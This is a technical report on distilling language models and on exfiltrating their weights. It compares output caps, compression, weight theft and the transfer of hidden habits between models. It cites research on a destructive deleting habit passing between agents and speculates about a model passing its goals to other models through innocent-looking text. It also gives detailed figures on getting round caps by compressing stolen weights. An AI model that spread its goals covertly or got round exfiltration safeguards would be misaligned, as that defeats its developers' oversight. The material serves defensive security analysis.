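L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's, and a lower loss is better. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with how good the student could have become without one. The researchers fitted the remaining constants to their results. As the student gets larger and trains on more tokens, the last part of the formula shrinks and the student approaches its teacher.

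In the formula, the teacher's size affects the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. If two teachers predict text equally well, their students should reach the same loss with the same number of tokens, even if one teacher has ten times as many parameters. This supports the earlier point that a larger weight file doesn't by itself mean a copier needs more answers.

A better teacher doesn't always make a better student. Beyond a certain point, the student can't match the teacher's predictions, and a stronger teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Someone training a small student may therefore gain nothing by copying the most capable model on the market instead of a weaker one.

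Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on human-written text. Distillation was more efficient if a teacher already existed and the student's training budget stayed below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training did at least as well. Someone copying a commercial model always has a teacher that somebody else has already paid to train.

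A copier can't use the formula to work out how many answers to collect. The students in the study started from random weights and trained on the teacher's full probabilities, whereas most copiers start from a base model and get only text. Loss on web text is also an imperfect measure of skills such as programming.

### What stays behind

A student model can't learn a rare fact from answers that never mention it. Training the 2023 students on a broad collection of chats didn't improve their factual knowledge, but training them on a collection about Wikipedia facts did. The copier has to know which facts to ask about, and nobody can list every fact a large model has learned.

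Breadth is harder to judge because developers usually test students on the skills they trained. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the journal version of the R1 report, gives results for R1 on about twenty benchmarks, including tests of factual knowledge, long-document understanding and detailed instruction following. DeepSeek's table for the distilled models covers only five, all in maths, science or programming.

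Smaller students also seem to be less reliable. When DeepSeek had each model answer the AIME problems 64 times and took its most common answer, the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students both scored 83.3%. With one attempt, they scored 55.5% and 72.6%. The smaller student could solve about as many of the problems but failed more often on any given try. That difference could matter a great deal in a long task, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows.

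A teacher may also have abilities that never appear in its outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether these pass to a student. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities, one starting as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students ended up matching the English-only model almost perfectly. But when trained on Korean text, the student that started as a bilingual copy quickly relearned Korean, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

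In a further experiment, the researchers used standard "unlearning" methods to suppress the bilingual model's Korean, then used that model as the teacher. The suppressed model relearned Korean quickly, so the ability was still there. A student that started from random weights and trained on the suppressed model's outputs learned Korean much more slowly. Experiments with arithmetic gave similar results, although one of the three unlearning methods worked less well there.

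The models had only about 100 million parameters, and Lee and colleagues gave the students full probabilities, so the evidence for large commercial models is indirect. It suggests that an ability that never appears in the teacher's answers mostly doesn't transfer to the student. If a model refuses to explain a dangerous technique, training a student on its refusals probably won't teach the student the technique. However, the student's base model may already know it, just as the first student above still had a latent ability in Korean.

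### Whether dispositions transfer

A student model can learn habits that show in the answers it trains on, such as tone or a tendency to refuse certain requests. The copier can also remove these habits. Anthropic considers illicit copies unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It published no measurements of this, but the claim is plausible because a copier has little reason to keep refusals in the training data.

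A student can also pick up habits that don't show in the text at all. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
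3. They train the student on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and count how often it says "cat".

Students often chose the teacher's animal much more than before training, although no animal appeared in their training data. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open-weight models. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

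They also gave a mathematical reason for this, which a simplified version makes clear. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its love of cats. On the number prompts, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

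Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, even if the prompts have nothing to do with cats. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because Δ then doesn't correspond to anything in the student.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even when the teacher and student started from the same model. It appeared when they trained LoRA, a common type of adapter, and was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text before the question. In one test with a Qwen student, training raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 9% to 50%, but the share was only 13% when the researchers left out the standard opening instructions used in training. They couldn't examine the stronger effect in OpenAI's models because OpenAI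 doesn't say how its training service works.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its teacher models had a habit of deleting things. When the teacher and student both had 8 billion parameters, students chose deletion 35.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before training, though separate training runs ranged from 9% to 60%. When their sizes differed, the rate rose by only 13 to 15 percentage points. Models of different sizes can't start with identical weights, so starting with the same weights may strengthen the effect without being necessary for it, unless the training data still contained visible traces of the habit.

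Hidden transfer is probably weak for most outsiders who copy a closed model, because they have to start from a different developer's base model. It would matter more to someone who can train a student from the teacher's own family. Transfer would probably also be weak if a model tried to pass on its goals to an unrelated student through innocent-looking text.

### When to call a student a functional copy

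A copier usually needs only a large fraction of the original's useful performance, as *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) notes, so a test for a functional copy doesn't have to demand a perfect match. The evidence above suggests five conditions:

1. The testers name the tasks, and how far the student may fall behind, before they see any results.
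2. Some of the tasks are new, and some lie outside the subjects that the training data covered.
3. Both models get the same tools, the same number of attempts and the same room to reason.
4. The testers repeat each test until the average settles.
5. They also test the student's base model.

Repeated testing matters because a model's score can vary widely from run to run. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) repeatedly tested the 32-billion-parameter R1 student. The student's scores ranged from 60% to 80% on AIME 2024 and from 62% to 76% on GPQA Diamond, so a single run could make it look better than R1 or 20 points worse. Over the first 25 runs, it averaged about 70% on AIME and 67% on GPQA Diamond.

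Testing the base model shows how much the student owes to its teacher:

share of the gap closed = (student − base) ÷ (teacher − base)

Suppose the teacher scores 80 and the student scores 72 after distillation. Distillation closed 80% of the gap between the base model and the teacher if the base model scored 40, but only 20% if it scored 70. The copier ends up with an equally capable model either way, but with the stronger base model they could have had most of that ability without the teacher, so the leaked answers did much less damage.

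With a margin of 10 points, the 32-billion-parameter student passes as a functional copy of R1 on GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and the two maths tests. With a margin of 5 points, it would pass only on MATH-500, according to DeepSeek's own scores. Those scores don't support calling it a copy of R1 in factual recall, writing or work with long documents. Without results for the student's base model, they also don't show how much of its ability came from R1.

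## How do the data volumes compare?

The 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models would fit on a cheap memory stick, while the weights of a leading model take up a terabyte or more. But those distilled models started from existing base models. Training a new model entirely on the original model's answers would require so much text that stealing the weights could be quicker.

### The three volumes

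The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The original model has one trillion parameters at 8 bits each, so its weights take up 1 TB.
- A token takes up 4 bytes as plain text.
- Text compresses to 0.09 of its plain size, the ratio that Rinberg and colleagues measured on real chats.
- The service normally sends out 1 TB of plain text a day, or 250 billion tokens, and the developer sets the cap at exactly that. If the developer compresses the answers, it lowers the cap to 90 GB.
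- Whoever takes the data can use the whole cap.
- A new model trained from scratch is as large as the original and needs 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla rule that Redwood Research used.
- Post-training an existing base model takes 800,000 examples, as it did for DeepSeek, with an average of 5,000 tokens each. The average is a guess at the length of a reasoning trace and its answer, not DeepSeek's figure.

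| What leaves the servers | Size with plain text | Size with compressed text | Time at 1 TB a day | Time at 90 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day | 11 days |
| Text to train a new model from scratch (20 trillion tokens) | 80 TB | 7.2 TB | 80 days | 80 days |
| Text to post-train an existing base model (4 billion tokens) | 16 GB | 1.4 GB | 23 minutes | 23 minutes |

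The times at 1 TB a day assume plain text, while those at 90 GB a day assume compressed text. If an intruder compressed the text while the developer still allowed 1 TB a day, collecting the text for a new model would take 7 days, and collecting the post-training text would take 2 minutes.

The post-training text is about 60 times smaller than the weights, or 700 times smaller after compression. It is also much less useful than the weights, since it yields at best a functional copy on the kinds of task that the examples cover.

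This comparison depends little on the guess of 5,000 tokens per example. The examples would take about 5 minutes to send at 1,000 tokens each, and about an hour and a half at 20,000 tokens each. The plain text would take up as much space as the weights only if each example were more than 300,000 tokens long.

The assumption that one person controls all the traffic is much less realistic, but the cap still doesn't stop distillation when that person controls only a small share. With a thousandth of the service's output, a copier would have the post-training text in 16 days, while a thief would need almost three years to extract the weights at the 1 TB cap and about 30 years at the 90 GB cap.

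### Why compressing answers doesn't slow distillation

Compressing the answers makes stealing the weights take 11 times as long but makes no difference to distillation. If the service sends out R tokens a day and each token takes up b bytes, the cap has to be at least R × b bytes a day. The two times are then

time to steal the weights = W ÷ (R × b)

time to collect the training text = (D × b) ÷ (R × b) = D ÷ R

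where W is the size of the weight file in bytes and D is the number of tokens the student needs. Better compression lowers b, which lowers the cap and slows down the weight theft. But the training text is made of the same kind of answers as the legitimate traffic, so it shrinks by the same factor as the cap, and b cancels out.

A customer who collects answers doesn't need to know about the compression, because the developer's outer data centre restores the full text before sending it on. An intruder inside the protected servers could use the developer's compression program, or a similar one, to send out more proprietary information per bit. Rinberg and colleagues list this among the risks of their work.

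The only way to make D ÷ R larger from the developer's side is to send out fewer tokens, which means serving customers less. (This assumes compression that preserves the exact text. If the developer sends only brief rewrites or yes/no answers, less of the strong model's writing leaves the servers, so a copier may learn less from each answer.)

### Compressed weights

The thief can also compress the weights. A developer can't sell a badly damaged model, but a thief can accept the damage if further training repairs most of it after the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed this way by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of performance.

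These factors are relative to weights stored at 16 bits. A one-trillion-parameter model then takes up 2 TB, so a factor of 16 reduces it to 125 GB and a factor of 100 to 20 GB. At the 1 TB cap, stealing 125 GB takes 3 hours and stealing 20 GB takes 29 minutes, not much longer than collecting the post-training text. At the 90 GB cap, the same thefts take 33 hours and a little over 5 hours, respectively.

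With a factor of 16, the developer's compression and the thief's almost cancel out. Compressing the answers slows the theft by a factor of 11, and compressing the 1 TB file to 125 GB speeds it up by a factor of 8. The theft then takes 1.4 days, compared with one day without any compression. With a factor of 100, the theft is faster than it would be without any compression. Rinberg and colleagues argue for tighter caps on the basis that weights are harder to compress than text, but this may not hold for a thief who accepts some damage to the model.

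The evidence for compression by a factor of about 16 is reasonable but comes from a very small model, Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Before compression, it scored 56.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it, it scored 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, a factor of about 28, it scored 48.4%.

The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, falling from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per parameter and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink by a factor of 160, because its restored weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They didn't test how well that model still answered questions. A defender should probably plan for a factor of 16, but factors of 100 or more are still speculative.

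Brown and colleagues say that compressing a model's weights cuts the time needed to steal them "from months to days". They assume a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, and a thief who compresses the weights by a factor of 32 and hides them in answers to as many as 200,000 accounts. By their formula, if the service sends only text, the theft takes about 16 years without compression and six months with it. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes about four months without compression and less than four days with it. "From months to days" is therefore a more accurate description for a service that sends images than for one that sends only text.

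These times are much longer than the ones in the table because the thief can use only about 0.02% of the text traffic. A longer theft is also more likely to be noticed. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief in the text-only case has less than a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed without compression and about an 83% chance with it.

Inference verification still helps against theft of compressed weights. It would limit a thief who wants to avoid being flagged to about 5 GB a day, so stealing 125 GB would take 25 days and 20 GB would take 4 days. Training a model to resist compression helped much less. When Brown and colleagues tried it, the cost to the thief rose by only 3% to 10%.

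They also examined a version of Greenblatt's idea of regularly rearranging the model's internals. A thief could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. They preferred a watermark, a hidden record in the weights of where and when a copy was made. The watermark survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. It would help trace stolen weights but not a distilled student, which has different weights.

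### The crossover

Distillation uses less of the output allowance than stealing the weights if the student needs fewer than W ÷ b tokens. For 1 TB of weights and plain text, this crossover is at 250 billion tokens, which is also the number of tokens the service sends out in a day. The crossover rises as text compresses better:

| How text leaves the servers | Cap | Time to steal 1 TB of weights | Text for a new model from scratch | Crossover |
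|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 TB a day | 1 day | 80 TB | 250 billion tokens |
| Compressed to 0.09 | 90 GB a day | 11 days | 7.2 TB | 2.8 trillion tokens |
| 0.1 bits per token | 3.1 GB a day | 320 days | 0.25 TB | 80 trillion tokens |

At a ratio of 0.09, the 20 trillion tokens for a new model are still far above the crossover. They are also above it at 1.4 bits per token, Rinberg and colleagues' other measure of the same compression, which puts the crossover at nearly 6 trillion tokens. Below 0.4 bits per token, the text becomes smaller than the weights. At Greenblatt's optimistic 0.1 bits, it takes up a quarter of the space, and sending it still takes 80 days, while stealing the weights takes 320. A cap tight enough to come close to Greenblatt's strong guarantee would therefore make even distillation from scratch faster than stealing the weights, although the copier would then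 have to pay to train a trillion-parameter model.

Compressing the weights lowers the crossover again. If the weights shrink to 125 GB, it falls to about 31 billion tokens for plain text and 350 billion for text compressed to 0.09 of its original size. At 20 GB, the plain-text crossover is 5 billion tokens, just above the 4 billion in the post-training example.

So with the text compression demonstrated so far, distillation saves bandwidth only if the recipient already has a good base model or can get one without using the protected servers, such as by downloading one or training one on public text. Brown and colleagues showed how much the starting point matters when they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model with random weights the same billion tokens of training that they used to repair their compressed models. It scored 25.6% on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

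By the 20-token rule, a student with fewer than 12.5 billion parameters could be trained from scratch on fewer than 250 billion tokens, which would take up less space than the weights even as plain text. But a student that small would have little chance of matching a trillion-parameter original across a broad range of tasks. Developers also train small models on far more text than the rule suggests. Brown and colleagues put Qwen2's training data at 7 trillion tokens, or about 4,700 for each parameter of the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

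### Checking the size and traffic assumptions

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimated the size of closed models by asking them 1,400 factual questions, many about very obscure people and places. A model has to store such facts in its weights, so the number of questions it answers correctly roughly indicates its size. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, and estimated that several closed models are probably larger than that.

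The true size of any one model could be about a third of Li's estimate or three times as large. If the estimate is 2 trillion parameters, for example, the weights could take up anything from 0.7 to 6 TB at 8 bits. Models that refuse many questions may also be larger than estimated, because the method counts a refusal as a fact the model doesn't know.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used a different test, which estimates only a model's minimum size, based on how well it predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The results for 21 closed models suggest that some developers' models have grown a great deal from one generation to the next, while others' have stayed below a fairly strict size limit.

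One terabyte is a plausible size for a model's weights, but it may be several times too low for the largest models. If the weights were 3 TB, stealing them would take 3 days at the 1 TB daily cap and 33 days at the 90 GB daily cap. Training an equally large model from scratch would take 240 days' worth of output. The post-training text would still take 23 minutes if the same number of examples were enough.

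Traffic is also hard to estimate, because companies usually publish the number of tokens their models process, including prompts. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that the company processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, up from 480 trillion a year earlier (Spider's Web, *Google pokazał swoją potęgę*, 2026). Software built by Google's customers accounted for about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day. If a tenth of those were output, which is only an assumption, Google would have sent these customers about 11 TB of text a day.

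That total covers many models, and a figure for one model is more useful here. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes reported in *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) that the model had processed 100 trillion tokens for customers' software by 4 December, or about 6 trillion a day. If a tenth of those were output, the model sent out about 2.5 TB of text a day, not counting Google's own apps.

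At 2.5 TB a day, stealing 1 TB of weights would take under 10 hours and collecting the post-training text would take 9 minutes. The assumed 1 TB a day is the right order of magnitude for a popular model but may be too low. If traffic keeps growing faster than weight files, a cap high enough to allow all that traffic will protect the weights less each year.

A customer also has to pay for the text. The Indian newspaper Sakshi, in *జెమినీ 4 నియాన్.. ‘సూపర్ ఇంప్రెసివ్’* (2026), gives Neon's price as $15 per million output tokens. At that price, the 4 billion tokens for post-training would cost $60,000, excluding prompts. The 20 trillion tokens for a new model would cost $300 million, more than the reported cost of training GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra.

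### Logits take up far more space than text

These figures are for ordinary text. An intruder on the servers could also record the logits, the scores that the model gives every possible next token. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, give the storage they need for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Each score takes 2 bytes. A shortened list needs another 4 bytes per score to identify the token. For the 4 billion tokens in the post-training example, the sizes before any compression are:

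| What the intruder records for each token | Bytes per token | Total size | Time at 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen token, as text | 4 | 16 GB | 23 minutes |
| The 15 highest scores | 90 | 360 GB | 9 hours |
| The 256 highest scores | 1,536 | 6.1 TB | 6 days |
| All the scores | 303,872 | 1,200 TB | More than 3 years |

The full scores take up over 1,000 times as much space as the weights. Earlier researchers had the same problem storing a teacher's scores on disk. Busbridge and colleagues calculated that the full scores for about 2 trillion tokens would take up 260,000 TB. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) kept at most 100 scores per token and still needed about 15 TB for 100 billion tokens, whose plain text would take up 0.4 TB.

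An intruder could save space by keeping only the highest scores, but researchers disagree about how much this harms the student model. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found that the top 15 tokens account for most of the probability at most positions, but noted that this alone doesn't show the student will write equally good answers. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, student models predicted text noticeably worse when trained on the top 128 scores than when trained on all of them.

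One explanation, from Khanbayov and Kurban, is that training on a shortened list usually rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%, so the student gets no signal about how much probability to leave for the other tokens. In their tests, this mattered less than the choice of teacher and student.

They also point to a more compact option, which is to send the much shorter list of internal numbers from which the model calculates all its scores. For Qwen3-8B, this list takes up 8,192 bytes per token. Anyone who also has the table that links those numbers to the vocabulary can reconstruct every score. For 4 billion tokens, the lists still total 33 TB, which would take 33 days to send under the 1 TB daily cap.

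Lowering the cap to 90 GB slows this kind of copying, unless the intruder can compress the scores as well as the developer compresses text. The 15 highest scores would then take 4 days to send, and the 256 highest more than two months. An intruder could send about 22 tokens of plain text, or 250 of compressed text, in the space taken up by one token's 15 highest scores. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found little difference between training on sampled answers and training on full probabilities, so an intruder with a limited allowance would probably do better to send text.

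## How small can the training data be made?

The post-training example in the last comparison used 800,000 answers and 16 GB of plain text. In early 2025, two groups got large gains in competition maths using about a thousand examples each, few enough to send as an email attachment. An output limit that still allowed the model to serve paying customers could not block so little text. But both groups started from a strong base model, and it is much less clear that so few examples could teach an ability the base model lacked.

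### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that already followed instructions well, on just 1,000 examples. They first collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. They selected the final 1,000 from these across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces. The selected examples came to 4.7 million tokens, and training on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

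The student solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 8 for its base model and 18 for Gemini, which closed 70% of the gap between those two models. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. Budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning, raised its AIME score to 17.

The choice of examples seemed to matter more than the number. Training on a random 1,000 from the same collection gave 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the chosen 1,000 and 53.3% for all 59,000. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the last two scores differ by one problem. Only about 54% of the chosen traces reached the right answer, which suggests that the student mainly learned how to work through a problem.

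In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on solutions to 817 maths problems, picked from tens of millions because even strong reasoning models often failed them. The student scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500. It also reached 66.7% on GPQA, up from 48.0%, although it had trained only on maths. Some of the solutions came from people and from several different models, so LIMO isn't a pure case of distillation. In a side experiment that comes closer, the same base model reached 51.5% on AIME 2024 after training on 500 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to old AIME problems.

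| Training set | Examples | Tokens | Plain text | Compressed to 0.09 | Time at 1 TB a day, as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 4.7 million | 19 MB | 1.7 MB | 2 seconds |
| LIMO | 817 | at most 13 million | at most 54 MB | at most 5 MB | at most 5 seconds |
| Earlier post-training example | 800,000 | 4 billion | 16 GB | 1.4 GB | 23 minutes |

LIMO's row assumes that every example filled the 16,384 tokens that the training allowed, so the real set is probably much smaller.

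The s1 figure excludes the answers that the researchers discarded. They used the length of Gemini's traces to choose questions, so Gemini first had to write all 59,000 traces, or roughly 850 MB of text. A customer would have to receive all of that text before choosing, but an intruder on the servers could choose there and send out only the 19 MB. Both amounts are far below a daily cap of 1 TB.

Anyone who reuses a published list of questions can skip most of this work. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions. The student trained on these traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, up from 26.7% for the original s1. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 49.6% on that test, and R1 scored 70.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek's student, which started from a version of Qwen without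 instruction training and also had to learn other subjects. DeepSeek also reports that its student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well above the 56.7% scored by the student trained on 1,000 R1 traces.

### Was the ability already there?

A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model competition maths, and Muennighoff and colleagues think the base model already knew it. They suggest that the trillions of tokens in its original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that their examples only activate that ability.

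Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples, which take up a few megabytes. It has the same design and number of parameters as the newer model, but its original training included less maths text, and of lower quality. After training on the examples, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH-500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%.

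Some evidence points the other way. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave s1's base model up to 64 attempts at each question and took its most common answer, it still fell short of the trained student. But a model that can solve a problem may still get it wrong most of the time, and voting would miss that ability. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether any of many attempts succeeds. It treats the wider question as open. Some studies find that such training mostly changes how a model behaves, while others find that models combine the simple skills they learned to solve harder problems they hadn't seen.

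Later work also suggests that small training sets teach format and style much faster than reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples in earlier experiments, while reasoning kept improving with more. Training on reasoning can also damage other abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a short round of reasoning training raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 44.3% on AIME 2024 but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, the instruction-following score fell to 40.5%. A student trained this way might pass as a functional copy in maths but be a worse general assistant than the model it started from.

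So the objection looks mostly right for maths, but it isn't very reassuring for a developer, because anyone can download a good base model and the free ones keep improving. The same examples that helped Qwen1.5 only a little helped Qwen2.5 a great deal.

### Adapting a model with a few hundred bytes

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, asked how little information has to be added to a model before it does a task well. They measure this as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score δ on a task T when the program can use the model's weights θ:

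C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) such that score(P, θ) ≥ δ

Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built many programs containing compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small adapters. They then recorded the shortest program that reached each score. Shorter programs may exist, so these figures are upper limits.

A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the open-weight model Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 150 KB raised Olmo3-32B's score to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that.

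The researchers also tried the smaller Olmo3-7B with random weights. Nothing they added got it above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. This is a cleaner test than the comparison between two generations of Qwen, and it supports the same conclusion, that the short program works because the pretrained model already contains nearly everything the task needs.

Other scores required larger programs. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 GB to reach its best GSM8K result, which is roughly the size of a complete set of new weights at 16 bits each.

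Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went lower still in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program scores the results. When they trained on worked examples instead, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. The 26 bytes would be useful only to someone with the same base model and adapter design.

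### Examples built for one student

s1 and LIMO use selected natural examples. Dataset distillation goes further by designing artificial ones, so that a student trained on a few of them performs like one trained on a large collection. *Multimodal Dataset Distillation Made Simple by Prototype-Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues. Dataset distillation compresses training data and, despite its name, doesn't need a teacher model.

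*EVLF* (2026), a study of images, gives the usual definition. If T is the full collection, S the small artificial one and θ₀ the student's starting weights, the designer looks for

the S that minimises the loss on T of θ_S, where θ_S = Train(S, θ₀)

In the standard approach, the designer trains a student on the current S, measures its loss on the real data, calculates how each part of S affected that loss, adjusts S and starts again.

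A model with a single weight w makes the method easy to follow. It predicts y = w × x, its loss is ½(wx − y)², and the real data call for w = 3. The student starts at w = 1 and takes one training step with a learning rate of 0.1. For an example with x = 1, the new weight is

w − 0.1 × (w − y)

The designer wants the student's weight to equal 3 after one step, and with w = 1 the solution is y = 21. The example "x = 1, y = 21" doesn't match the real data, where y should be 3, but a single step on it moves the weight to exactly 3.

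A student that starts at w = 0 ends at 2.1 instead. One that starts at w = 5 ends at 6.6, further from 3 than it started. A designed example relies on how a particular training step changes particular weights, so it usually works poorly for a student that starts elsewhere or trains differently. A designer can look for examples that work from many starting points, but must then give up some of the tricks that made the set so small.

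This dependence alone would not prevent someone from using the method to copy a language model, since the sender and receiver could agree on a published base model and a fixed training program. The greater obstacle is that nobody seems to have made the method work at that scale. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) found that most work on text had used small models and simple classification tasks, and that nobody had reported the full cost of a real application.

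A later paper, *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), shows that ordinary-looking text can steer individual weights quite precisely. The researchers trained a text generator to rephrase Wikipedia passages so that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would change in a chosen way when trained on them. After 96 steps, the directions in which 441 of its weights had moved formed a QR code that a phone could scan. But this took 98,304 passages, more than 200 for each square of the code, so it is a very inefficient way to send data.

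### How much sampled answers can reveal

Information theory puts an upper limit on how much the receiver can learn about the teacher from a set of answers. Before seeing any answers, the receiver doesn't know which of many possible teachers wrote them. Let p(x) be the probability that the actual teacher writes the text x, and let m(x) be the average probability of x across all the possible teachers. Let q(x) be the probability of x under a reference model, which can be any model fixed before the answers arrive, such as an open-weight base model.

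1. The text x gives the receiver log₂(p(x) ÷ m(x)) bits of information about the teacher. If every possible teacher would have been equally likely to write x, this is zero.
2. Adding and subtracting log₂ m(x) gives log₂(p(x) ÷ q(x)) = log₂(p(x) ÷ m(x)) + log₂(m(x) ÷ q(x)).
3. Now average over the possible teachers and everything they might write. The left side becomes the average KL divergence between teacher and reference. The first term on the right becomes I, the expected information about the teacher. The second becomes the KL divergence between m and q, which can't be negative.
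4. I is therefore no larger than the average KL divergence between teacher and reference.
5. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns into a sum:

I ≤ Σₜ average KL(teacher's probabilities for token t ‖ reference's probabilities for token t)

In the earlier example, the teacher's and student's probabilities for the word after "The kettle is" had a KL divergence of 0.15 in natural logarithms, or about 0.21 bits. If that student serves as the reference, this is the limit for the token. Recording which word the teacher drew takes about 1.2 bits on average, even for someone who knows the teacher's probabilities. Most of what the receiver gets is therefore the outcome of a random draw, and at most 0.21 bits are information about the teacher.

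If we assume that the 4.7 million tokens in s1 averaged the same divergence, they would carry at most about a million bits (124 KB) of information about the teacher, while the text itself takes up 19 MB. A reference that predicts the teacher better lowers this limit, because there is less left to learn.

The limit measures the number of bits, not their usefulness. One bit that identifies which of two methods solves a whole class of problems might be more useful than a thousand bits recording that the teacher uses "large" more often than "big". The limit also applies only to answers sampled normally from the teacher. A sender who picks the words deliberately can hide any message in them, and the limits from inference verification apply to that case instead.

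### Describing a model by its training

A closely related calculation gives the amount of information in a whole model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in data into the structure that a model with limited computing power can learn, called epiplexity, and the part that stays unpredictable. A long list of random passwords contains a lot of information but almost no epiplexity, because learning the first thousand doesn't help predict the next one.

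Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a way to send a trained model that pays almost only for the structure:

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained student and the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of texts from it.
2. The sender uses a teacher to accept one text from the list, by a rule that makes the accepted texts follow the teacher's probabilities.
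3. The sender transmits that text's number, which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student.
4. Both sides train their student on the text and repeat the process with the improved student.

The total number of bits sent is the length of a description of the finished student. For models with 100 million parameters, this method took 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than sending the training text with arithmetic coding. Models trained on 20 tokens per parameter took about 1 bit per parameter in total. Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

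At 1 bit per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter student would take up 125 GB. The text to train such a student from scratch took up 7.2 TB in the earlier comparison, even when compressed. So in principle, distillation from scratch could need far less bandwidth than the size of its text suggests, about as little as sending weights compressed by a factor of 16. This estimate extrapolates a long way from results on much smaller models.

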